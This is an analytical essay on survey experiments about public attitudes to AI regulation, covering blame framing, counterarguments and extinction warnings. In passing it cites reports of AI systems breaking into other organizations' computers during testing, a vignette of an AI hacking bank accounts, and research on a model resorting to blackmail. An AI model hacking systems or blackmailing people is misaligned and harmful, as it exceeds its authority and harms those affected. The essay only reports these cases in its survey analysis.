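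The differences may also be too small to trust. Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) describes a similar test of 21 messages on 5,474 people. If those people were split evenly among the messages and a control group, each group would have about 250 people, and each effect would have a margin of error of nearly nine points. The firm presumably uses a more efficient design, such as showing each person several messages or adjusting for how they voted before. But according to a news report quoted in Eschaton's *the message factory* (2025), the firm doesn't share its method, so outsiders can't tell whether 1.9 points is reliably more than 0.6.

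### The reply from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation

On March 19 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a reply titled *Polling as Propaganda*. The reply calls the presentation a Democratic messaging document and objects to its questions, headlines and sample advertisement.

The objection to the questions is strongest for the choice between workers and tech profits. One option offers workers help, while the other includes "eliminating jobs in the US." ITIF points out that this assumes a conflict between workers and companies, although technology that raises productivity can raise living standards for both. People might have answered quite differently if helping workers had meant higher prices or slower medical progress. The 58% to 20% result is therefore a poor measure of how many would accept a real trade-off.

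ITIF is less convincing when it argues that the firm primed people with talk of a rigged economy and a stacked deck. The stacked-deck phrase comes from the presentation's introduction, which was written for its readers, not for survey respondents. The 64% comes from a December survey in which people could also answer that America is mostly fair. The choice between workers and profits was in a separate survey three months later.

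The complaint about selective headlines applies to both sides. ITIF prefers the finding that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% are pessimistic. Another question found that 69% expected AI becoming more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, but ITIF dismisses that question as science fiction. Both findings are on the same slide as a third, which the reply leaves out, that 39% were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 18% were optimistic.

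None of this affects the randomized result, because a badly worded poll question can't change a video's effect on its viewers. The objection to the advertisement is relevant to that result, however. The sample script claims, without citing a source, that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says that estimates from mainstream research are nowhere near this. If the script was among the tested videos, random assignment still gives a sound estimate of its effect, but a version with a defensible figure might persuade fewer people. ITIF also says that the firm measured how well the false claim moves voters, but the firm measured the effects of whole videos, and this script is one from a collection of more than 1,000. How much the claim matters depends on how many of the other AI videos made similar claims.

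### Candidates who side with or against AI companies

Blaming AI companies also appeals to many conservatives. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 voters for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws. The survey combined a national sample with larger samples in Michigan and five Republican states.

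Participants read five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names. The most popular was Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, which 60% agreed with. Republican senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man and installs "a rich and powerful elite" had 44% agreement. When OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress were shown, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. White House adviser David Sacks wanted to cut red tape so that American companies win, and 35% agreed while 21% disagreed. Investor Marc Andreessen claimed that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 32% agreed while 31% disagreed.

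Hawley's quotation is the only one that attacks the powerful. It drew more agreement than any of the three that favored the industry, but 16 points less than the Pope's, in which he asks developers to take responsibility without accusing them of anything. But few people would object to his call for moral discernment, so the gap may have little to do with blame.

Toscano and Stone also asked whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations. Support was 70% if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. It fell to 58% for a major error in a legal case and 43% for incorrect help with studying. People were about as willing to punish a company for misuse by a terrorist or a loss of control as for a teenager's suicide, the kind of present harm that campaigners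 often consider easier to win support on. All five penalties come after the harm, so the answers don't show support for rules that would prevent it.

In the survey's randomized part, each participant heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who held one of three positions, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The positions were making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, and speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Trump and Harris voters both favored candidates who supported liability. In the states where Trump did best, both groups were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation. Republican voters in Democratic states somewhat favored such candidates, which contradicts the conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes.

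Because the positions were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that liability for harm to children is more popular than the other two. It is weaker evidence about votes, because no group heard about a candidate without a position on AI and people had to judge how their own vote would change. Toscano and Stone advise treating those judgments with caution. The experiment also didn't include a candidate who proposed to prevent a catastrophe. The liability position combined blame for companies with protection for children, so either could explain its appeal.

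### The same harm with a different culprit

To isolate the effect of blame, researchers would have to describe the same harm to every participant and vary only who is blamed for it. A few experiments come close, but they vary how AI is described more than whether anyone is blamed.

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about a chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose dangerous health advice puts patients in the hospital. One version made the chatbot the grammatical agent of the harm, and the other made it an instrument. On a scale from 1 to 100, students held the company most responsible (70 on average), then the AI (49) and the patients (43). These averages barely differed between the versions. A more detailed analysis found that describing the AI as an agent made students hold the company less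 responsible, but the effect was close to what chance could produce.

A larger study found no such effect. Hou and colleagues asked 815 participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms. Neither humanlike descriptions of AI nor the "Doomsday" packet noticeably changed how much people blamed the developer. The packet readers' answers were about three times as likely if it had no effect on this blame as if it had one, although this analysis compared readers only with their own earlier answers. Learning that AI is dangerous apparently doesn't lead people to hold its makers more responsible, so a campaign meant to do that would have to accuse them explicitly.

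People blame different parties depending on whom a survey mentions. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI to make money and it did so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45, but the story included no developer. YouGov asked Britons about AI systems that had broken into other organizations' computers during internal testing, and 56% held the company that built and deployed the system most responsible. Individual researchers or engineers came second at 14%, and the AI was not among the reported answers. The students in Petersen and Almor's study could blame either the AI or the company, and they blamed the company more. These last two results are in some tension with the FrameWorks theory that people overlook companies. People may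 talk about bad users when they speak freely but choose the company when a survey lists it. If so, arguments that blame companies would mostly remind people of a view they already hold.

### Taxes, liability or safety rules

Most of the evidence on blame is about compensation. In Blue Rose Research's polling, 55% said tech companies should be financially responsible for the American jobs AI eliminates, while 24% said they should be free to profit as much as the market allows. A tax on AI profits could pay for retraining without making any model safer. It might also give the government a financial interest in the industry's growth.

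In the British poll, after the reports of AI systems breaking into other computers, 64% supported legal liability for the damage and 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing, while 24% favored self-regulation. This gives some reason to expect that blaming companies for careless testing would increase support for regulation more than blaming them for lost jobs, because the natural remedy for a lost job is money rather than rules about testing. The poll had no comparison group, however, so it can't show whether blame increased support for liability or regulation.

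*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on stronger measures. It analyzes a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI, including systems smarter than humans. The table shows how much support differed, in standard deviations, with each extra standard deviation of trust or perceived risk, after accounting for the other attitudes and demographics.

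| Attitude | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |

People who distrusted the companies were somewhat more likely to want a slowdown, but support for bans was much more strongly associated with how dangerous people thought AI was. If these associations are causal, accusations that make people angrier at a company but no more afraid of its product would do little to increase support for a ban. The associations may understate the effect of distrust, though, because people who stop trusting a company may also see its product as riskier, and controlling for perceived risk leaves out that part of the effect.

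The last row points to a risk for populists. Telling voters that the whole system is rigged may also reduce their trust in government, and voters who expect regulators to serve the rich have less reason to want more regulation.

### Whether blame divides the parties

The two decks from Blue Rose Research allow a comparison of how Harris and Trump voters reacted to different kinds of blame:

| Position | Harris voters | Trump voters |
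|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite | 88% | 41% |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if this limits tech profits | 67% | 50% |
| Hold tech companies financially responsible for jobs AI eliminates | 64% | 46% |
| Don't leave AI decisions to a small group of private tech companies | 72% | 68% |
| Pay for worker protection by taxing AI profits rather than large fortunes | 47% | 50% |

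The parties differ by 47 points on the general claim about elites but by only four on the claim about who should make decisions on AI. Trump voters were also slightly more willing than Harris voters to choose a tax on AI companies over a tax on personal fortunes. A message about a few companies making decisions for everyone could therefore appeal to both parties, while one about billionaires and a rigged country would face a large partisan gap from the start.

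Politicians have reasons to widen that gap. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) describes Democrats weighing a populist campaign against tech billionaires, partly because the industry had aligned itself with Trump's White House. The New Republic calls public anger at Big Tech a huge opportunity for the party. A message chosen to raise support for Democrats could also lead Republicans to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. The video experiments would not detect this, since a message can win votes for Democrats while making Republicans less willing to support a safety law.

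## Whether support for regulation survives opposing arguments

Most Americans still favor rules for AI in polls that include an argument against them. But these polls can't show how much the opposing argument reduced support. The few randomized experiments that can measure this mostly concern jobs, privacy and other present harms. They suggest that a warning about the drawbacks of regulation lowers support more than an argument for regulation raises it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who read about AI catastrophe still support safety rules after hearing an opposing argument.

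### What one-sided tests leave out

In most experiments on AI warnings, people read only one side, but in a real campaign they would also hear from AI companies and rival politicians. Suppose 60% of a control group support a safety law, a warning adds five points, and an industry argument about lost innovation subtracts eight. A campaign that tested only its own message would expect 65% support but get 57%.

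The warning may still be worth using, because support would be 52% without it. But it adds the full five points only if neither message changes the effect of the other. If the industry argument directly rebuts the warning, the warning may add less or nothing, as may have happened when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under its arguments.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman did much of the standard research on competing messages. They studied frames, which are messages that emphasize one consideration, such as free speech or public safety when an extremist group wants to hold a rally. In experiments published in 2007, they found that a frame's strength, meaning how compelling people find it, mattered more than how often people heard it. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out. A weak frame did little against a strong one and sometimes pushed people the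 other way. In later experiments, they separated the messages by days or weeks. The more recent message usually had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had formed a firm opinion at the start were harder to move. A warning about AI could therefore persuade people in a survey experiment but have little effect on a vote if opponents advertise just before it.

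### Three tests of robustness

Pollsters often call support for AI rules robust, but they may mean any of three things:

| Test | What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in objection | Give everyone both sides in the question | How many people favor the policy despite the objection |
| Rewording | Ask about similar policies in different words | How much support varies between questions |
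| Random exposure | Show an opposing message to a randomly chosen group | How much the message changes support |

Most of the evidence on AI comes from survey questions that include an objection to regulation and from reworded questions. To measure how much an objection changes support, pollsters would also have to ask a randomly chosen group the same question without it, and they rarely do.

### The AI Policy Institute survey

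The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. In an often-quoted result, 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation when they had to pick between the two. Respondents also preferred the standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI, by 66% to 21%. The institute reports that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached" and that the forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection.

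The full question wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) doesn't support that description. Under the "no regulation" option, users would be responsible for any illegal activity and producers of AI models would face no additional rules. The option included no reason to want this, such as faster innovation, lower costs or competition with China. The standards option did include a reason, which was to address extreme risks, including the use of AI to create bioweapons and AI evading human control. Of the ten questions that made people choose between two approaches to AI or data centers, only three included an argument for the side that lost.

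The institute also reports that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The table lists the objection, if any, in each question.

| Oversight option | Alternative | Objection in the question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | None | 78% | 8% |
| Safety tests before release | Oppose | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
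| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | Innovation, staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review before release | Oppose | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% |
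| National-security testing | Oppose | Government influence over companies, slower development | 59% | 23% |

Support ranged from 59% to 71% on the six questions that included an objection. These results suggest that most people want oversight even when reminded of its drawbacks, and they are better evidence of this than the 78% figure. However, each objection was only a sentence or part of one, and each question also gave a reason for oversight. None of the eight questions mentioned China. A separate question on shared international standards did, and support was 55%, with 26% opposed.

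Support also depends on the alternative offered. Only 8% chose no regulation, but 19% to 24% chose a milder alternative, such as voluntary review or company-led standards. The 78% therefore includes people who want some rules but would be content with light ones.

Apparently everyone answered all eight questions on oversight. The institute's methodology mentions split-sample experiments, in which random groups answer different versions of a question, but the toplines don't label any policy question as answered by only some people, as they do the question about whom people voted for in 2024. People who have just supported one kind of safety review may support the next to be consistent. If respondents answered in the printed order, they had also read repeatedly about bioweapons and cyberattacks, and about a "serious risk of losing control", before they chose between standards and no regulation.

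That last phrase comes from one of three statements about human control that included no objection. In response to it, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. On the other two, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Someone who opposes a new federal agency could easily agree with all three statements.

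The standards result also appears in AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, an earlier survey of places with close elections. In states with competitive Senate races, 81% preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation, compared with 81% and 8% in toss-up House districts. This consistency shows that the result doesn't depend on one unusual sample, but it doesn't show that support would survive a good argument against regulation.

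### When the alternative changes

Support for banning AI systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. The institute sensibly concludes that most people who chose the ban over no regulation were rejecting an unregulated industry rather than calling for prohibition.

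Support for banning local data centers fell less sharply. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep new ones out of their community and 21% would allow them. When the alternative included safety rules, 38% chose the ban and 47% would allow new data centers. Support for the ban dropped by 18 to 20 points among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

That drop could occur without anyone changing their mind, because the second question offered data centers on better terms. The rules in that question could include security standards, transparency and help for displaced workers as well as safety requirements, so the drop can't be attributed to safety alone. The institute concludes that voters mainly oppose data centers without rules, but 38% still wanted no data centers.

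The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails. Those figures come from a third question, where the only other choice was a data center without guardrails. When people could also refuse the data center altogether, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the version with guardrails, and Democrats were evenly split between that version and a ban.

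### Polls that present both sides

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, presented a much longer set of objections. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or medical coverage, to pass tests before use. Participants rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against, which alternated and ended with one against.

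Between 77% and 84% of participants found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each objection convincing. The most convincing objection, at 69%, was that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and build their own bias into the tests. Other objections were that companies can address risks faster than the government, that existing laws already make companies liable, and that testing would raise prices and slow innovation. After all ten arguments, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it. At least about 48% of participants must therefore have found the argument about bureaucrats convincing and still favored testing.

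People can accept that a policy has a real drawback and still think it worthwhile, so rating an objection "convincing" is weak evidence that it will change their position. The supporting arguments also drew stronger reactions, with 33% to 47% of respondents calling each one very convincing, compared with 19% to 25% for the objections. In Chong and Druckman's terms, the two sides' frames were probably not equally strong.

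Even so, the survey had no control group. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal 6 or higher, but not all of them were enthusiastic. The tests were for legal compliance, privacy, security and bias, so the result may not carry over to tests for dangerous capabilities.

Participants also considered an international treaty to ban weapons that fire without a human decision. Sixty percent found it convincing that countries or terrorist groups outside the treaty would gain an advantage, but 74% still favored working toward the treaty. Support for shared AI standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey was lower, at 55%, but much of the gap may come from the answer options. In that survey, 19% chose "not sure", an option the Maryland survey didn't offer. Among those who took a side on shared standards, 68% were in favor.

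Two earlier polls measured support for a pause in AI development. In March 2023, an open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. YouGov asked about this pause in three ways and found support of 58% to 61%. In April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a similar question that also gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral.

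The opposing view may explain part of the drop of seven to ten points. But Rethink Priorities also wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000, and the two organizations recruited people differently. One YouGov version also included a short statement of opposition, and support for the pause was 60%, about the same as in the other versions. Briefly mentioning disagreement therefore seems to have reduced support only a little in YouGov's poll, and by at most about ten points in Rethink Priorities' poll.

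Even nearly identical questions can produce larger gaps. Rethink Priorities found 70% in favor of a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with 21% opposed. A Monmouth University poll had asked almost the same question three months earlier and found 55% in favor and 41% opposed. Since support differed by 15 points between polls with similar wording, a gap of seven to ten points is not good evidence that one added sentence changed people's answers.

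### Randomized arguments against regulation

Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, randomized the opposing argument itself. They surveyed about 3,500 people in each of five countries (France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden) in March and April 2023. Everyone rated six policies, such as giving unions more say over new technology, taxing firms that replace workers with software or robots, and regulating platforms like Uber more strictly. People read the policies in one of four forms:

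- The policy alone.
- The policy with an argument that it would protect workers or small businesses.
- The policy with an objection, for example that it could reduce economic growth and make the country less competitive, or raise prices.
- The policy with both.

The objection lowered support, while the argument about protection raised it only slightly. Kuo and Gallego found that reading both changed people's support by roughly the sum of the two separate effects, so support fell overall. The pattern was very similar in all five countries.

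Additivity has a precise meaning here. Let $P$ be 1 for people who read the protection argument and 0 for everyone else, and let $O$ do the same for the objection. Average support is then

$$\text{support} = a + bP + cO + d(P \times O)$$

Support in the control group is $a$, the protection argument adds $b$, the objection adds a negative amount $c$, and $d is the extra effect of reading both. Additive effects mean that $d$ is about zero. The argument then raises support as much among people who have read the objection as among people who haven't, but it doesn't reduce the objection's effect. With about 4,400 people in each group, the survey could usually have detected a $d$ of around four percentage points on a yes-or-no question. A one-sided test assumes that an argument's effect doesn't depend on whether people also read the objection, and that was approximately true here.

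*Preferences over AI Regulation*, a later experiment by Gallego and Kuo, tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government regulation. It surveyed people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024, and covered areas including privacy, misinformation, security, job replacement and discrimination. All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in most of the countries. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation lowered support the most. The abstract ranks the effects but doesn't give their sizes, so we can't tell from it whether arguments about costs would turn a majority against regulation.

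Several things could explain why objections had more influence. Support for some of the policies may already have been so high that arguments in favor could raise it only a little. People may also have already thought of the benefits but not the costs. In the European experiment, the protection argument usually named a limited group, such as older and less educated workers, while some of the objections concerned the whole economy. A catastrophe would threaten everyone, so warning of one might better counter an argument about growth, but it is also less certain and less familiar than a rise in prices.

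Opponents seem to gain more by criticizing regulation than by praising AI. Positive texts about AI didn't detectably lower support for regulation in the experiments by the Georgia State team and by Brodeur and colleagues. Someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to regulate it, but an argument about the drawbacks of regulation gives them a reason to oppose it. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison of their effects.

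The Gingrich-linked survey suggests that the objection about China may reduce support for regulation more than any other. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning about AI catastrophe, an argument that regulation would give China the lead in AI, both, or neither, and then ask whether they support mandatory safety tests. Detecting a five-point effect of either message would take about 2,900 people. Detecting whether the warning reduces the objection's effect by five points would take about 11,700.

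### Broad principles and specific rules

Support is usually highest for principles that leave the details open. In one Gallup survey, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the US government to create rules for private companies, and 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set of rules. Supporters of a general principle can imagine whichever rules they like, and opponents have no specific cost or agency to attack.

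That doesn't prove that broad principles lose less support when someone argues against them. To find out, researchers would have to randomize both the objection and how specific the policy is, and no published experiment on AI appears to have done so. Some specific policies also have strong support after objections. In the Maryland survey, 80% favored labels on deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people or events) after reading objections about free speech and bureaucracy, slightly more than the share who favored testing.

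Support for regulation also falls when people have to choose between regulation and development, though a majority usually still favors regulation. When YouGov asked people in seven EU countries in 2025 which was more important, 55% to 73% in each country chose effective regulation.

The preference for safety looks even more modest when people compare complete proposals. In the seven-country conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, participants read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then chose between two proposals for regulating it. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. That figure includes pairs of proposals with the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose safety about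 60% of the time, assuming the features were assigned evenly.

This result is far from 78% to 8%, mainly because both proposals would regulate AI and one explicitly aimed to promote innovation. In the same experiment, even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. Many people who would accept regulation for safety would apparently also accept regulation to promote innovation.

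## Whether extinction warnings backfire or read as hype

Critics say extinction warnings put people off or give AI companies free advertising. No randomized experiment appears to have shown that the warnings backfire by leaving readers less worried about AI, or less willing to regulate it, than a control group. The evidence suggests instead that a frightening article can be less credible than a hopeful one, and that some people find extinction hard to believe. Almost nobody has tested whether warnings from AI executives make their companies' products more attractive.

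### Four ways a warning could fail

A message backfires if it lowers support compared with a control group. Weak messages are easily mistaken for ones that backfire. Suppose 60% of a control group support an AI regulator, compared with 66% of people who read a hopeful article and 63% of those who read a frightening one. The frightening article is less persuasive than the hopeful one, but it still raises support by three percentage points.

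A warning could be weak or backfire for any of four reasons, and each requires different evidence:

| Reason | How readers react | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | They resent the attempt to scare them | Readers feel pressured, and a calmer version of the same argument persuades more of them |
| Death | They avoid an upsetting subject | People turn away from the warning more often than from one that is equally alarming but not about dying |
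| Disbelief | They find the claim far-fetched | Readers find extinction less believable than a milder catastrophe, and the warning moves them less as a result |
| Advertising | They conclude that the product must be powerful, or that the speaker is selling something | The warning makes AI products more attractive, or persuades fewer people when an AI company delivers it |

A gentler tone might win over readers who feel manipulated by an extinction warning, but it would do little to persuade those who doubt the claim or the speaker's motives.

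Most survey experiments detect avoidance poorly because researchers pay people to read the text. Outside a survey, someone who dislikes thinking about death can scroll past an extinction warning. To measure avoidance, researchers could show people a page of headlines, randomly vary whether one of them mentions extinction, and record who clicks on it.

### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

The most relevant experiment on tone comes from an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, who randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

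Participants then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings the most, followed by the mixed one and the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% chose the top rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for that difference is about 3 to 11 percentage points.

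The fearful article also cut the share of people choosing the lowest rating to a third of the control group's level. This is evidence against backfire, because a warning that raised the average but hardened a minority against it should have increased that share.

However, readers found the fearful article less credible. Johanna's analysis suggests that fear raised perceived risk while low credibility limited the increase. This evidence is weaker than the comparisons between groups, because researchers can't randomly assign how frightened readers feel or how much they believe. People who already thought AI was dangerous may have been both more frightened by the article and more likely to believe it.

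All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. An automatically generated summary under Johanna's post nevertheless says that the hopeful appeal raised support more. Johanna attributes the higher support after the hopeful article partly to the article's credibility and partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. Feeling hopeful did not seem to be the cause, and people who felt more fear were more likely to support the agency.

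Fear had its largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The article had this effect even though the survey question summarized both sides of the debate. People who felt hopeful after reading were less likely to support a pause. Perhaps good news about safety research makes people think a regulator is worth having but a pause is unnecessary.

The experiment used only one article for each tone, so it can't separate the effect of tone from other differences between the texts, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. For example, the fearful article may have been particularly well written. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without robust hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some of the differences are due to chance. The comparison with the control group is more reliable than the ranking of the three articles, and it shows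 that at least one frightening text about AI catastrophe raised both concern and support for regulation.

### Why people disagreed with the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities' survey shows in more detail what people find hard to accept. It asked about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In a new sample, 31.2% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities sorted their written explanations into themes. The last column converts each share into a percentage of everyone surveyed.

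| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

People who raised the most common objection often disputed the comparison with nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others named climate change, and younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%). These people may still want something done about AI. Rethink Priorities notes that they could reject the comparison with nuclear war without becoming less concerned about AI.

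Most of the other themes are forms of disbelief. Some people who rejected extinction still wanted careful monitoring of AI, or feared what governments would do with it. Rethink Priorities therefore suggests that communicators may face a trade-off, because a more severe outcome makes a warning more serious but less plausible. An experiment could test this by warning some people about extinction and others about severe harm, with the warnings otherwise identical. The objection that AI is not a threat yet was easier to make in 2023, when one participant pointed out that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably.

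None of the themes was manipulation, marketing or the unpleasantness of thinking about death, though a few people complained about "doom and gloom", which Rethink Priorities counted under benefits. The absence of these themes is only weak evidence that such reactions are rare, since people who avoid a subject may not know why. The survey also didn't measure opinions before people read the statement, so it can show why people disagreed but not whether the statement changed their minds.

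### Seismic's three explanations

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the paper by Seismic and its partners that ranked extinction last among six themes, offers three psychological reasons why such warnings fail:

- **Avoidance of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview or dismissing the message.
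- **Poor grasp of exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps doubling. If AI speeds up its own development, an accurate forecast may therefore seem absurd.
- **Lack of personal reference.** People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* supports all three explanations with research from other fields. It cites work on cancer care conversations and advertising for avoidance of death, and general psychology for exponential growth and personal reference. The three organizations describe their ranking of 18 messages as validation, but the ranking did not test any of these explanations. They did not measure whether participants thought about death, could estimate growth, or saw a message as relevant to themselves.

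The idea that people avoid thinking about death also explains the ranking poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than those about existential risk, though both are about mass death. Messages about children came second, and focus-group participants repeatedly brought up the suicides of two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. People evidently will engage with a story about death if they can picture the person who died, which suggests that personal reference is the better explanation.

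The paper's example of a successful campaign raises the same difficulty. It credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with mobilizing the public. The organizations explain in a footnote that many viewers remembered the Second World War and that everyone knew about Hiroshima. This may explain why viewers found the danger real, but not why a film full of death did not trigger their defenses.

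Johanna's experiment provides a little direct evidence against avoidance. People who read the fearful article had stronger intentions than the control group to look for more information about AI risk and to talk about it, whereas avoidance would have weakened those intentions. The effects were small, and people may not act on their intentions.

A poor grasp of exponential growth could explain disbelief in only some warnings. It might lead people to dismiss a forecast that AI will improve itself within a few years, but a warning that a terrorist could use an existing model to make a weapon doesn't depend on exponential growth. An experiment could give a randomly chosen group a short lesson on doubling before they read the self-improvement forecast, then test whether they found it more believable than people who had no lesson.

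### People who became less worried

The three organizations name "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a claim most people are likely to dismiss. It is the title of the book Soares discussed at Harvard, where far more participants raised their estimate of the risk than lowered it. None of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments lowered their estimate, and their confidence in their estimates rose 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

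With so few newcomers, the true share whose estimates would fall could still be as high as 18%. Kestin and Soares also had participants choose from seven broad ranges, such as 40–60%, so drops within a range would not have appeared. People inclined to avoid the subject could also have chosen not to attend.

An experiment found no backfire among AI experts either. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned them one of four readings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on the dangers of several technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, and one complained about a reading's "usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the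 final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate backfire.

The first round of the AI Impacts test had the most downward movement in participants' estimates, but those participants had also read counterarguments. Estimates rose overall in later rounds without counterarguments.

### Whether warnings sell AI

Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Critics on the left popularized this argument, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later made versions of it.

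The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. In this account, audiences infer that if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, did not test whether audiences reason this way. The themes Serazio reports from more than 70 AI commercials include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies make a more ordinary pitch in paid advertising.

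People who call extinction warnings hype may mean that the warnings make AI seem more capable, make people distrust the speaker, or attract investors. These effects need not occur together. For example, a customer who dismisses a warning as marketing has no reason to be more impressed by the product.

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. But a product can seem more dangerous without seeming more useful. Hou and colleagues came closer to testing perceived usefulness. They gave participants a "Doomsday" packet, which included Anthropic's research on a model that resorted to blackmail, and asked whether AI would equal or surpass doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether participants would prefer an AI in those jobs, and whether AI would replace experts and human interaction.

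The combined answers barely changed after people read the packet. Hou and colleagues calculate that the data were about seven times as likely if the packet had no effect on this measure as if it had one. That counts against the idea that frightening people about AI makes them think more highly of it as a worker. But this analysis compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and just one of the packet's three texts came from an AI company.

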